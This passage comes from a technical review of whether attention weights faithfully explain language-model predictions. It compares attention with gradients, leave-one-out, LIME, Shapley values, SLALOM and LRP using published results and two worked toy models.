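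In model A, removing "brilliant" lowers the probability of a positive review to 0.531, and removing "plot" as well lowers it to 0.438, so the decision flips after two of the four tokens are removed. In model B, every token score is positive, so the prediction stays positive whichever tokens are removed. If the decision for a text still hasn't changed when only one item is left, Serrano and Smith replace the attention layer's output with a vector of zeros. They exclude the text if that doesn't change the decision either.

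Removing tokens in order of attention weight often flipped the decision with fewer removals than a random order did, but ordering them by gradient worked better. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient order required fewer removals outnumbered those for which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

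With a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over all the words, the decision often changed only after a large share of the words had been removed, whichever ranking set the order of removal. Texts in these models usually have hundreds of tokens, so the few dark words in a heatmap can't be the whole reason for the decision. Far fewer removals changed the decision when the encoder was a convolution that saw only two neighbours on either side of each word, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Of the models without an encoder, the one whose decisions were hardest to change needed more than half of the attention items removed for between 0.5% and 12.4% of texts, depending on the ranking.

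In models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better, although the product of the two was often better still. Among the models with one attention layer, those without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder. Serrano and Smith take the contrast in rankings between the two kinds of model as a sign that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions, and suggest that this may partly explain Jain and Wallace's results.

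The comparison with gradients is slightly biased against attention weights. Serrano and Smith compute gradients for the class the model originally predicted, so a high gradient marks an item that supports that class. A high attention weight may mark an item that opposes it, and removing such an item makes a flip less likely. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could be defined as influence on any class, but they don't test that definition.

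### Attention weights have no sign

The running example shows what the attention weights don't capture. The table gives the weighted sum after each removal at the attention layer, with the probability of a positive review in brackets.

| Removed | Attention weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 1.850 (0.864) | 1.862 (0.866) |
| the | 0.10 | 2.056 (0.887) | 1.869 (0.866) |
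| plot | 0.20 | 2.188 (0.899) | 1.853 (0.864) |
| was | 0.10 | 2.111 (0.892) | 1.869 (0.866) |
| brilliant | 0.60 | 0.125 (0.531) | 1.850 (0.864) |

In model A, "brilliant" is the only token whose removal lowers the sum. "Plot" has the second-highest weight, but removing it makes the model more confident, because rescaling shifts weight to "brilliant". Removing a token lowers the sum only if its score is above the weighted average. The hidden state at "was" favours the negative class, but the heatmap gives "was" the same shade as the neutral "the". In model B, removing "brilliant" lowers the sum by only 0.012.

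In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often attention weights mislead. Their test removes the token with the largest score in absolute value and records the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction, $\Delta C$. The explanation fails if the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever the model becomes more confident without the most attended token. In one example, a model answered "donut" when asked what a girl in a photograph was eating, and its confidence rose by 0.12 when they removed the 10% of image regions with the most attention.

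The test covered six tasks and three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token. The table shows the share of failures, averaged over the three methods.

| Scores | LSTM, convolutional and other non-transformer models | Two transformers that answer questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
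| Input times gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

In the simpler models, attention fails about a third of the time but is clearly better than random scores. In the transformers, attention scores from the last layer are barely better than random, and ordinary gradient methods don't help much either. The best method for the transformers, which combines attention and gradients from all layers, still fails 21% of the time.

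Liu and colleagues attribute much of attention's failure to its lack of a sign, but their results support this only in part. On Yelp reviews, attention alone failed in 31% of cases. Multiplying it by the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16%, but multiplying it by the gradient's absolute value, which adds no sign, reduced it to 15%. Failure rates with the sign and the absolute value were 18% and 7% on AG News, and 27% and 25% on questions about images. The size of the gradient therefore helps at least as much as its sign, presumably by putting a more relevant token at the top. Using both reduced failures to between 2% and 6%.

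Passing the test is weak evidence because the test ignores the size of the change. At the attention layer, both A and B pass, since removing "brilliant" lowers the probability in each, though by only about 0.001 in B. But a failure is a serious problem for anyone who presents the darkest word as a reason for the prediction. Liu and colleagues compared texts that passed with texts that failed and found that other common measures don't detect these failures.

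### Removing words from the input

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures of input ablation that most later work uses. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected tokens are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected tokens remain, so a low value is good, despite the name. DeYoung and colleagues score a ranking by computing each metric for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the results.

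They applied both measures to a model that runs BERT, then an LSTM, then one attention layer. These are the comprehensiveness scores on five data sets:

| Tokens ranked by | Film reviews | FEVER (checking claims) | MultiRC (reading questions) | CoS-E (common-sense questions) | e-SNLI (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.105 |
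| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.437 |

Removing the most attended tokens lowers the predicted probability hardly more than removing random ones, except on film reviews. Results are more mixed for sufficiency, which measures how far the probability drops when only the top-ranked tokens remain. On film reviews, it drops by 0.097 with the most attended tokens and by 0.330 with random ones, but on e-SNLI attention does worse than chance, with a drop of 0.583 against 0.487. LIME leads partly because it fits its scores to the model's output on texts with words missing, which is nearly what the test measures. DeYoung and colleagues also compared the rankings with evidence that people had marked. Attention came first on five of their seven data sets, so it was often more plausible than faithful.

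Researchers still use tests of this type. To evaluate attributions for models that process images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) removes tokens from the highest score to the lowest, then restores them in the same order. It removes and restores them in at most 20 groups, rather than one at a time, to save computation.

### Broken texts and redundant evidence

As Bastings and Filippova warned, removing tokens may change the output just because the shortened text is odd. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The score always depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training. That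 output depends largely on the random starting values and training settings, which people don't expect to affect an explanation.

One remedy is to add to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with tokens removed. It also changed the scores of explanations. For example, LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points.

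Sufficiency can be too easy to achieve when the texts are unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues tried many random subsets of each text's words and kept the one that best preserved the prediction. With that subset, the probability of the original prediction on SNLI rose by an average of 1.5 points for ordinary models but fell by 15.4 points for models trained on damaged texts. An ordinary model may therefore be highly confident on fragments that don't contain the evidence it normally uses.

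This remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model without retraining it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. If the intervention is masking, the definition requires the model to have been trained on masked text.

Redundant evidence causes a different problem, even if every shortened text looks natural. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95 if it contains "brilliant", "superb" or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both at zero, yet removing both lowers the probability by 0.45. A null result after one removal therefore doesn't show that the word was irrelevant. Likewise, the many unflipped decisions in Serrano and Smith's table don't show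 that the top sentences were irrelevant. Removing tokens in groups helps only if the ranking puts the redundant words in the same group.

### Comparing with random tokens

A raw score of, say, 0.62 means little without knowing what other tokens would have scored. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens and compute how much of the prediction survives:

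$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(r)$ is the score with only the selected tokens intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score on an empty input. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" it gives 0.72, and with nothing 0.50, so the two words retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. If they retain more of the signal than 46 of 50 random selections, their win rate is 92%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

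The random selections also produce broken texts, so much of the effect of oddness cancels out. Some of it probably remains, because a few adjectives and a random mix of words may not be equally odd. Basu and Chakraborty also handle the other 80% of the tokens in two ways, by deletion and by retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other texts in the data set after filtering out words that give away the label.

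The experiment used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 texts per data set, with attention averaged over all layers and heads. The table gives win rates in percent, which this report averaged over the seven models.

| Data set | Attention, deletion | Gradient, deletion | Models in which attention wins under deletion | Attention, retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short reviews) | 57.2 | 47.1 | 7 of 7 | 53.1 |
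| IMDB (long reviews) | 68.8 | 64.7 | 6 of 7 | 74.5 |
| e-SNLI (entailment) | 73.5 | 59.4 | 6 of 7 | 65.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 56.4 | 48.5 | 6 of 7 | 54.3 |

Under deletion, attention beats the gradient in 25 of 28 comparisons, which reverses the older result for recurrent models. Attention's win rate is below 50% in 4 of the comparisons, while the gradient's is below 50% in 14. In the gorgeous movie example, the gradient selected "a" and "movie" and did worse than every random selection. Basu and Chakraborty recommend gradients for topic classification, but their deletion results on AG News favor attention.

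Attention's advantage over chance is modest on short reviews and news, however, and individual results are unstable. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama on e-SNLI, attention's win rate is 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with retrieval infill. For Qwen on the same task, it is about 77% with both methods, and this agreement makes the Qwen result much better evidence. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompt wordings, and the gradient beat attention by 11.8 points under one of them. Replacing tokens with an "unknown" marker instead of deleting them reduced attention's win rate for the same model and task from 59.8% to 12.9%.

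The ranking also differs for BERT. On IMDB, Basu and Chakraborty found that tokens selected by the gradient beat random ones by a statistically significant margin in 57.4% of reviews, compared with 33.2% for tokens selected by attention. On their other four data sets for BERT, neither method reached significance on any text.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some measures replace token embeddings with zeros at random, with probabilities based on the tokens' scores, instead of cutting the ranking off at a fixed point. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the kept tokens preserve the model's next-token probabilities. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability instead and measures how much the output changes. Higher values are better for both.

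*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method with larger scores keeps more text. On IMDb reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132 and attention got 0.052, but the random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. The problem is especially serious for attention because raw weights that sum to 1 would keep one token on average, however long the text.

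Their correction raises every score to a power $a$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t^{\,a} = \pi$$

Here $s_t$ is any method's score between 0 and 1. For the weights 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60 and a target of one half, $a$ is about 0.446, and the four tokens stay with probabilities of 0.36, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.80. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, but every method keeps two tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

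When the amount of text is controlled for, last-layer attention beats random scores on sufficiency in both models tested, by 0.493 to 0.427 in the first and 0.461 to 0.365 in the second. On comprehensiveness it is close to random, with 0.768 against 0.779 in the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the second. The first model's comprehensiveness average is misleading because BoolQ scores are on a much larger scale than those of the other four data sets and dominate the result. Without BoolQ, attention leads by 0.567 to 0.502. On SST-2, though, removing the most attended tokens affected the prediction less than removing random ones in both models.

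Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, has the best average comprehensiveness in both models, but no method is clearly best on sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods fail to identify the most important tokens.

The correction isn't yet standard. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), published three months later, reports that its own method scores highest for faithfulness on Soft-NC and Soft-NS. But it also reports the same ranking from classical deletion measures and from tests that retrain the model.

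Basu and Chakraborty's win rates also measure how well a prediction is preserved when only the selected tokens remain, so both studies provide evidence that the most attended tokens in language models tend to help preserve a prediction. The evidence that removing those tokens changes the prediction is weaker. Redundancy could explain this, because a text can contain one set of words sufficient for the prediction among the most attended tokens and another among the rest.

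## Comparing attention with black-box and gradient methods

Ablation tests use attention only to decide which tokens to remove. Jain and Wallace compared the methods more directly by scoring every token with leave-one-out and with gradients, then checking whether attention ranked the tokens in the same order.

### Weak correlations in recurrent models

The leave-one-out score for a token is the total variation distance (TVD) between the original prediction and the prediction without that token. The gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Both scores are unsigned, so the comparison doesn't penalize attention for lacking a sign.

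The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between attention and each score, with one value per class (per task for bAbI). In the averaging encoder, each hidden state depends only on its own token.

| Data set | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |
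| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, tasks 1 to 3 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

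Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means that two methods put 70% of the token pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. The τ between attention and gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM, which mixes information across tokens, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder, which does not.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to agreement here because it depends so much on text length. The correlation between attention and gradients was significant in almost every IMDb review but in only about 59% of SST sentences, although the average τ is slightly higher on SST. For unrelated rankings of 19 tokens, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so τ must exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level. For a hospital summary of 1,858 tokens, a τ of 0.03 is enough.

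A more serious problem is that τ depends mostly on how the methods rank irrelevant words. Suppose two methods agree on the ten most important words in a 179-token review, and on their order, but rank the other 169 words at random. Only 1,735 of the 15,931 pairs involve one of the ten, so τ averages 0.11. If instead one method puts the other's top ten words last and the two agree on everything else, τ is 0.79, even though they disagree completely about which words matter most. With a τ of 0.37 on IMDb, the methods could therefore agree fully on the important words or not at all.

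Jain and Wallace concede that agreement might be strong for the top-ranked tokens alone, but reply that noise from irrelevant words should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two agree with each other much better than either does with attention. The average difference in τ is more than 0.2 in one comparison and about 0.25 in the other, and SNLI is the only exception. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of attention's weaker agreement. But gradients and leave-one-out may agree about unimportant words because both pick up small, real effects on the output, so the comparison doesn't establish that attention is inaccurate for the important ones.

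The high figures for the averaging encoder also partly result from how the gradient score is calculated. If the encoder doesn't mix tokens and the attention weights stay fixed, changing a word affects the output only through that word's hidden state, which the model multiplies by the word's attention weight. Each word's gradient score therefore contains its attention weight as a factor. In a BiLSTM, changing one word alters many hidden states, and each is multiplied by its own attention weight.

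### Why attention and removal give different rankings

The weighted-sum form of the output makes it possible to work out exactly how removal relates to attention. Let $f = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$ be the output before $\sigma$. If we remove token $i$ at the attention layer and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the new output is

$$f_{-i} = \frac{f - \alpha_i s_i}{1-\alpha_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f - f_{-i} = \frac{\alpha_i\,(s_i - f)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

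The gradient with respect to the token's attention score $e_i$, the number that goes into the softmax, is similar. Raising $e_i$ increases $\alpha_i$ at a rate of $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ and reduces every other weight $\alpha_j$ at a rate of $\alpha_i\alpha_j$. Adding up the effects on the output gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i s_i - \alpha_i\sum_j \alpha_j s_j = \alpha_i\,(s_i - f)$$

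*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) derives both expressions for a model of this form. Each has two factors, the token's attention weight and how far the token's own score lies from the weighted average. The heatmap shows only the attention weight.

The table shows the results of several methods for model A, where $f = 1.85$. In the Shapley calculation, the value of a coalition of tokens is the output the model would give if only their hidden states remained, and the value of the empty coalition is zero.

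| Token | Attention $\alpha$ | Contribution to the sum $\alpha s$ | Gradient $\alpha(s-f)$ | Drop after removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0 | −0.185 | −0.206 | −0.132 |
| plot | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.270 | −0.338 | 0.028 |
| was | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.235 | −0.261 | −0.357 |
| brilliant | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.690 | 1.725 | 2.310 |

"Brilliant" ranks first in every column. "Plot" ranks second by attention, contribution and Shapley value, but last by gradient and removal. Its score is positive but below the average.

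If we ignore signs, token $i$ outranks token $j$ under removal when $|s_i - f|\,\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$ is larger for $i$ than for $j$. The ranking therefore matches attention if the tokens' distances from the average are equal or grow with the weights. It also matches if the distances shrink as the weights grow, provided that the weights vary more than the distances. This happens in model A, where "brilliant" is closest to the average, at 1.15, and "was" is farthest, at 2.35. "Brilliant" still ranks first because it has so much more weight.

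A match is much harder when signs are kept. The gradients $\alpha_i(s_i - f)$ always sum to zero, so unless all token scores are equal, some tokens raise the output and others lower it. For the rankings to match, the tokens that raise the output must have the largest weights, and among those that lower it, tokens with more weight must lower it less. The token "plot" breaks the second condition. For model A, τ between attention and removal is 0.91 without signs and 0.18 with them.

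In model B, the drops after removal are −0.007 for both "the" and "was", 0.010 for "plot" and 0.012 for "brilliant". The attention weights have the same order, including the tie, so τ is 1 whether or not the drops keep their signs. By this measure, attention explains B better than A, even though removing any hidden state in B changes the probability by less than 0.002. This is possible because a rank correlation does not depend on the size of the effects.

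Gradients and removal also disagree because of the denominator $1-\alpha_i$. They differ by only 1% when a token's weight is 0.01, but at a weight of 0.99 the drop after removal is a hundred times the gradient, because a small change in the attention score barely moves a weight that is already close to 1. Gradients with respect to attention scores therefore understate the influence of the tokens that dominate a heatmap.

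Anyone who has a classifier with one attention layer and a linear output can compute these quantities from the hidden states and the final layer's parameters, without running the model again. The results describe hidden states, so they apply to words only if each word's hidden state doesn't mix in information from other tokens.

### Gradients and LIME in a one-layer transformer

Lopardo and colleagues derived similar formulas for a transformer, this time with respect to the input itself. Their model has one attention layer with several heads, and averages the heads' outputs to make a prediction. It omits residual connections and the usual nonlinear network after the attention step. For a single head, let $s_t = W_\ell v_t$ be the token score, where $v_t$ is the token's value vector and $W_\ell$ the final layer. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is then

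$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{att}}}}\,W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding, $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn embeddings into values and keys, $d_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the length of a key, and $q$ is the query of the special token from which the model predicts. With several heads, one averages the expression over them.

The $W_v$ term reflects the change in the token's score at a fixed weight. The $W_k$ term reflects the change in its weight and contains the same $\alpha_t(s_t - f)$ as before. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the whole gradient is proportional to $\alpha_t$, which may explain some of the correlation between gradients and attention. They warn that this need not hold in deeper models.

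The formula also shows that the two methods can agree even when neither reflects the effect of removing a token. If a token's score equals the average, the second term vanishes, leaving $\alpha_t$ times a vector that is the same for every token. Gradient length therefore ranks such tokens exactly as attention does, even though removing any of them at the attention layer changes nothing.

LIME replaces missing words with an "unknown" token in this analysis. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues find that the coefficient of the word at position $t$ approaches

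$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \tilde\alpha_t \tilde s_t\right)$$

where $\tilde s_t$ is the score of the unknown token at that position, and $\tilde\alpha_t$ is the weight it would receive there if it had replaced every word. A word therefore gets a coefficient near zero if it contributes about as much as the unknown token would, however dark it is in the heatmap.

The result depends on several assumptions. All the words in the text must be different. The text must be long, but much shorter than the model's maximum input. The padding that fills the remaining positions must also receive attention. Attention scores and value vectors must stay within fixed bounds. LIME must draw many copies of the text, weight them almost equally, and penalize large coefficients only slightly.

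The formula also omits the output $f$. When the weights are small, replacing a single word with the unknown token changes the output by about $\alpha_t(s_t - f) - \tilde\alpha_t(\tilde s_t - f)$, so the formula should be most accurate when the output is near zero or when the unknown token would receive about as much attention as the word.

Lopardo and colleagues checked the formula on a model trained on IMDb reviews. For a review with 99 tokens, its predictions were close to the coefficients from five runs of LIME, even though some words occurred more than once. Over the test set, the distance between the predicted and actual coefficient vectors averaged 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how long the vectors are.

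The worked example is a sentence that contains both "questionable" and "popular". Averaging attention over the heads, or taking the maximum, makes "popular" the most important word, but no other method does. Every method treats "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input mark it as negative. The formulas show that "popular" can receive the most attention and still score low under LIME if its contribution is similar to the unknown token's.

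They also trained a transformer with six layers of six heads and compared first-layer attention with LIME on one negative review. Attention had a Pearson correlation of −0.424 with the signed LIME coefficients and 0.672 with their absolute values. In that review, attention was fairly good at identifying which words affected the prediction but not at showing the direction of the effect, though one review is too little to generalise from.

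Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights, mainly because both methods take the later layers into account. They consider it an advantage that when a token has $s_t = 0$, its attention weight has no influence on its LIME coefficient. But in model A, "the" has $s_t = 0$, and deleting it still raises the output by 0.206 because its attention weight goes to the other tokens. Replacing it with a neutral token of the same weight would leave the output unchanged. Both results are correct, and they differ because deletion and replacement change the input in different ways.

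### Disagreement without error

Disagreement between attention and another method does not necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. Neely and colleagues compared methods on BiLSTMs and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and, according to Lopardo and colleagues, rejected agreement as a criterion except where there is a proper ground truth. In 2022, Neely's group again found a lack of correlation between methods, especially in complex settings, and questioned whether an ideal explanation exists.

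They also point out in their later paper that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. For example, one method might score four tokens 0.91, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and another 0.91, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The scores never differ by more than 0.02, and anyone looking at the two heatmaps would draw the same conclusion. But three of the six pairs of tokens are in the same order and three are in the opposite order, so τ is 0.

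Methods can also disagree substantially without any of them making a mistake. In Model A, "plot" has a Shapley value of 0.028, but in the removal test its presence lowers the output by 0.338. Estimation error can't explain this difference, since we know every number in the model and calculate both values exactly, without sampling. The values differ because removal compares the full text with a text that lacks only "plot", while the Shapley value also includes cases in which "plot" is added before "brilliant", when its score of 0.5 still raises the output.

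This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument from low correlations, but it doesn't establish attention weights as explanations. Leave-one-out and Shapley values each measure a precisely defined change in the output. An attention weight is only one factor in such a change, so interpreting it as an effect requires the other factor too.

One can also compare explanation methods without treating any method's ranking as correct. Lopardo and colleagues describe a study by Thorne and colleagues (2019), who used an LSTM to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Thorne's group selected words according to each explanation method and measured the accuracy of predictions based on those words. LIME did better than attention, but this kind of comparison again raises the problem of shortened texts.

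### Two scores for each token

If attention is one factor and the token score another, an explanation can report both, as Leemann and colleagues propose. They argue that an additive model can't describe a transformer. In an additive model, each token has a single weight $w$, and the output is a constant plus the sum of the weights.

Their proof uses a text that repeats one word. Every copy has the same value vector and the same attention score, so each of $k$ copies gets a weight of $1/k$. The average of $k$ identical vectors is the vector itself, so the output doesn't depend on $k$. But in an additive model, every further copy adds $w$ to the output. For example, model A would give 3.0 for both "brilliant" and "brilliant brilliant", while an additive model with $w = 3$ would give 3.0 and 6.0.

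The argument also applies to several heads and layers, and to weights that depend on a token's position. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone. The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to the embeddings. Transformers could in principle use this information to count the copies, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size couldn't learn to undo the softmax for every possible text.

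They tested this with artificial texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, whose labels depended on the sum of the words' weights. When they gave the trained transformers texts that repeated "perfect", the output hardly changed with the number of copies, and adding layers didn't help. A simple fully connected network followed the additive rule well. "Perfect" had a true weight of 1.5, but its Shapley values in BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

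The transformers had learned something other than the additive rule, and the Shapley values reflected what they had learned. Explaining the model therefore failed to recover the rule behind the data, but this isn't evidence that the Shapley values misdescribed the transformers. The proof also covers all texts of all lengths, whereas LIME only has to approximate the model around one text. Leemann and colleagues claim that additive explanations can't predict a transformer's behaviour accurately, but the size of the error near a given text has to be measured.

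Their alternative, SLALOM (the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $u$, and predicts

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

This is the weighted sum from models A and B. The value corresponds to the token score, and the importance to the attention score before the softmax. But SLALOM is a black-box method, because it fits both numbers to the model's outputs and doesn't read its attention weights. Leemann and colleagues also applied it to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

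It takes a few queries to recover model A's numbers. "The" alone gives 0 and "brilliant" alone gives 3.0, so these are their values. Together they give 2.571, so "brilliant" has 2.571/3.0 = 0.857 of the weight, or six times as much as "the". The difference in importance is ln 6 = 1.79, which equals the difference between their attention scores. In general, a vocabulary of $n$ words needs $2n-1$ queries if the model has exactly this form.

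Leemann and colleagues warn that this minimal procedure is numerically unstable. In model B, for example, the output is 1.80 for "the", 1.87 for "brilliant" and 1.86 for the pair, so the share is again 0.06/0.07 = 0.857. An error of 0.01 in the output for the pair would change the share to 0.714 or 1. In practice, Leemann and colleagues therefore fit SLALOM to thousands of samples.

The researchers tested SLALOM by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each method's explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method. Some of this advantage may come from fitting this version of SLALOM to copies of the text with only a few tokens missing, much like those in the test. In tests of token ranking alone, SLALOM did about as well as Shapley values.

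The value and importance scores contain different information. On IMDb, value had an average rank correlation of 0.643 with word scores from a simple word-counting classifier, compared with 0.338 for importance. Leemann and colleagues also suggest that importance best predicts which words people mark as relevant, but the evidence for that is thin. For BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, importance scored 0.724 on average and value 0.716, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOM, value scored higher, at 0.739 compared with 0.712.

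They combine the scores into one, $\alpha_i v_i$, and rank tokens by it. They present this as equivalent to ranking by the gradient $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, but in general the two rankings match only if $F = 0$. In model A, "plot" ranks second by $\alpha_i v_i$ and last by the gradient.

### Shapley values built from attention

Attention can also be used inside an established explanation method. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reports that earlier work had proved that attention weights themselves can't be Shapley values, although a processed version called attention flow can. The paper therefore uses attention to define the game whose payoff the Shapley values divide, which avoids running the model on many subsets of the tokens.

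They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. The resulting matrix $M$ has an entry for each pair of tokens. In the simplest version, the worth of a coalition $S$ is the sum of the entries from the special classification token to the members of $S$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$$

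Under this definition, a token adds the same amount regardless of which tokens are already there. Its Shapley value is therefore $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$, which is just the attention-times-gradient score. A second version assigns worth to pairs of tokens. Shapley's formula then divides each pair's worth equally between its two members, apart from a correction for single tokens that shrinks as the text gets longer.

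Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the values are faithful to the simplified game but approximate the model only as well as the game does. In models A and B, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is the token score, so the method would assign each token $\alpha s$ if that is positive. In model B, "brilliant" would get 1.12, or 60% of the total. Shapley values calculated from B's actual outputs, with zero for an empty coalition, are between 0.44 and 0.50 for all four tokens, because any one of them alone produces nearly the full output. The attention-based version keeps the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values but does not show this redundancy.

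### Holding attention constant in BERT

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token, so approximating it in a single backward pass would be useful. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. At an attention layer, LRP must either give the attention weights a share or treat them as fixed coefficients for the value vectors.

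*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP 2025) compares CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, with AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the weights and the softmax. With a BERT classifier on SST and IMDb, CP-LRP's scores correlated better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP's did. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

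This gives some support to Jain and Wallace's decision to keep attention fixed when computing gradients, although they used a different method and mostly recurrent models. It doesn't support using raw weights, because CP-LRP multiplies the weights by what the tokens contribute and traces that contribution through the rest of the network.

Contributions that correlate highly with leave-one-out can also disagree with it about individual tokens. In model A, each token contributes $\alpha s$ when attention is held constant. The Pearson correlation between these contributions and the leave-one-out drops is 0.99 because "brilliant" dominates both, but the two have opposite signs for "plot".

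You et al. found that the best method depends on how the methods are evaluated. AttnLRP was worse at approximating leave-one-out but better in tests that insert or delete tokens in order of importance. They also proved that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different explanations for the same function. For example, when a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the explanation depends on the order of multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns the three numbers relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 for each number in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

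### What can be independent of the explanation method

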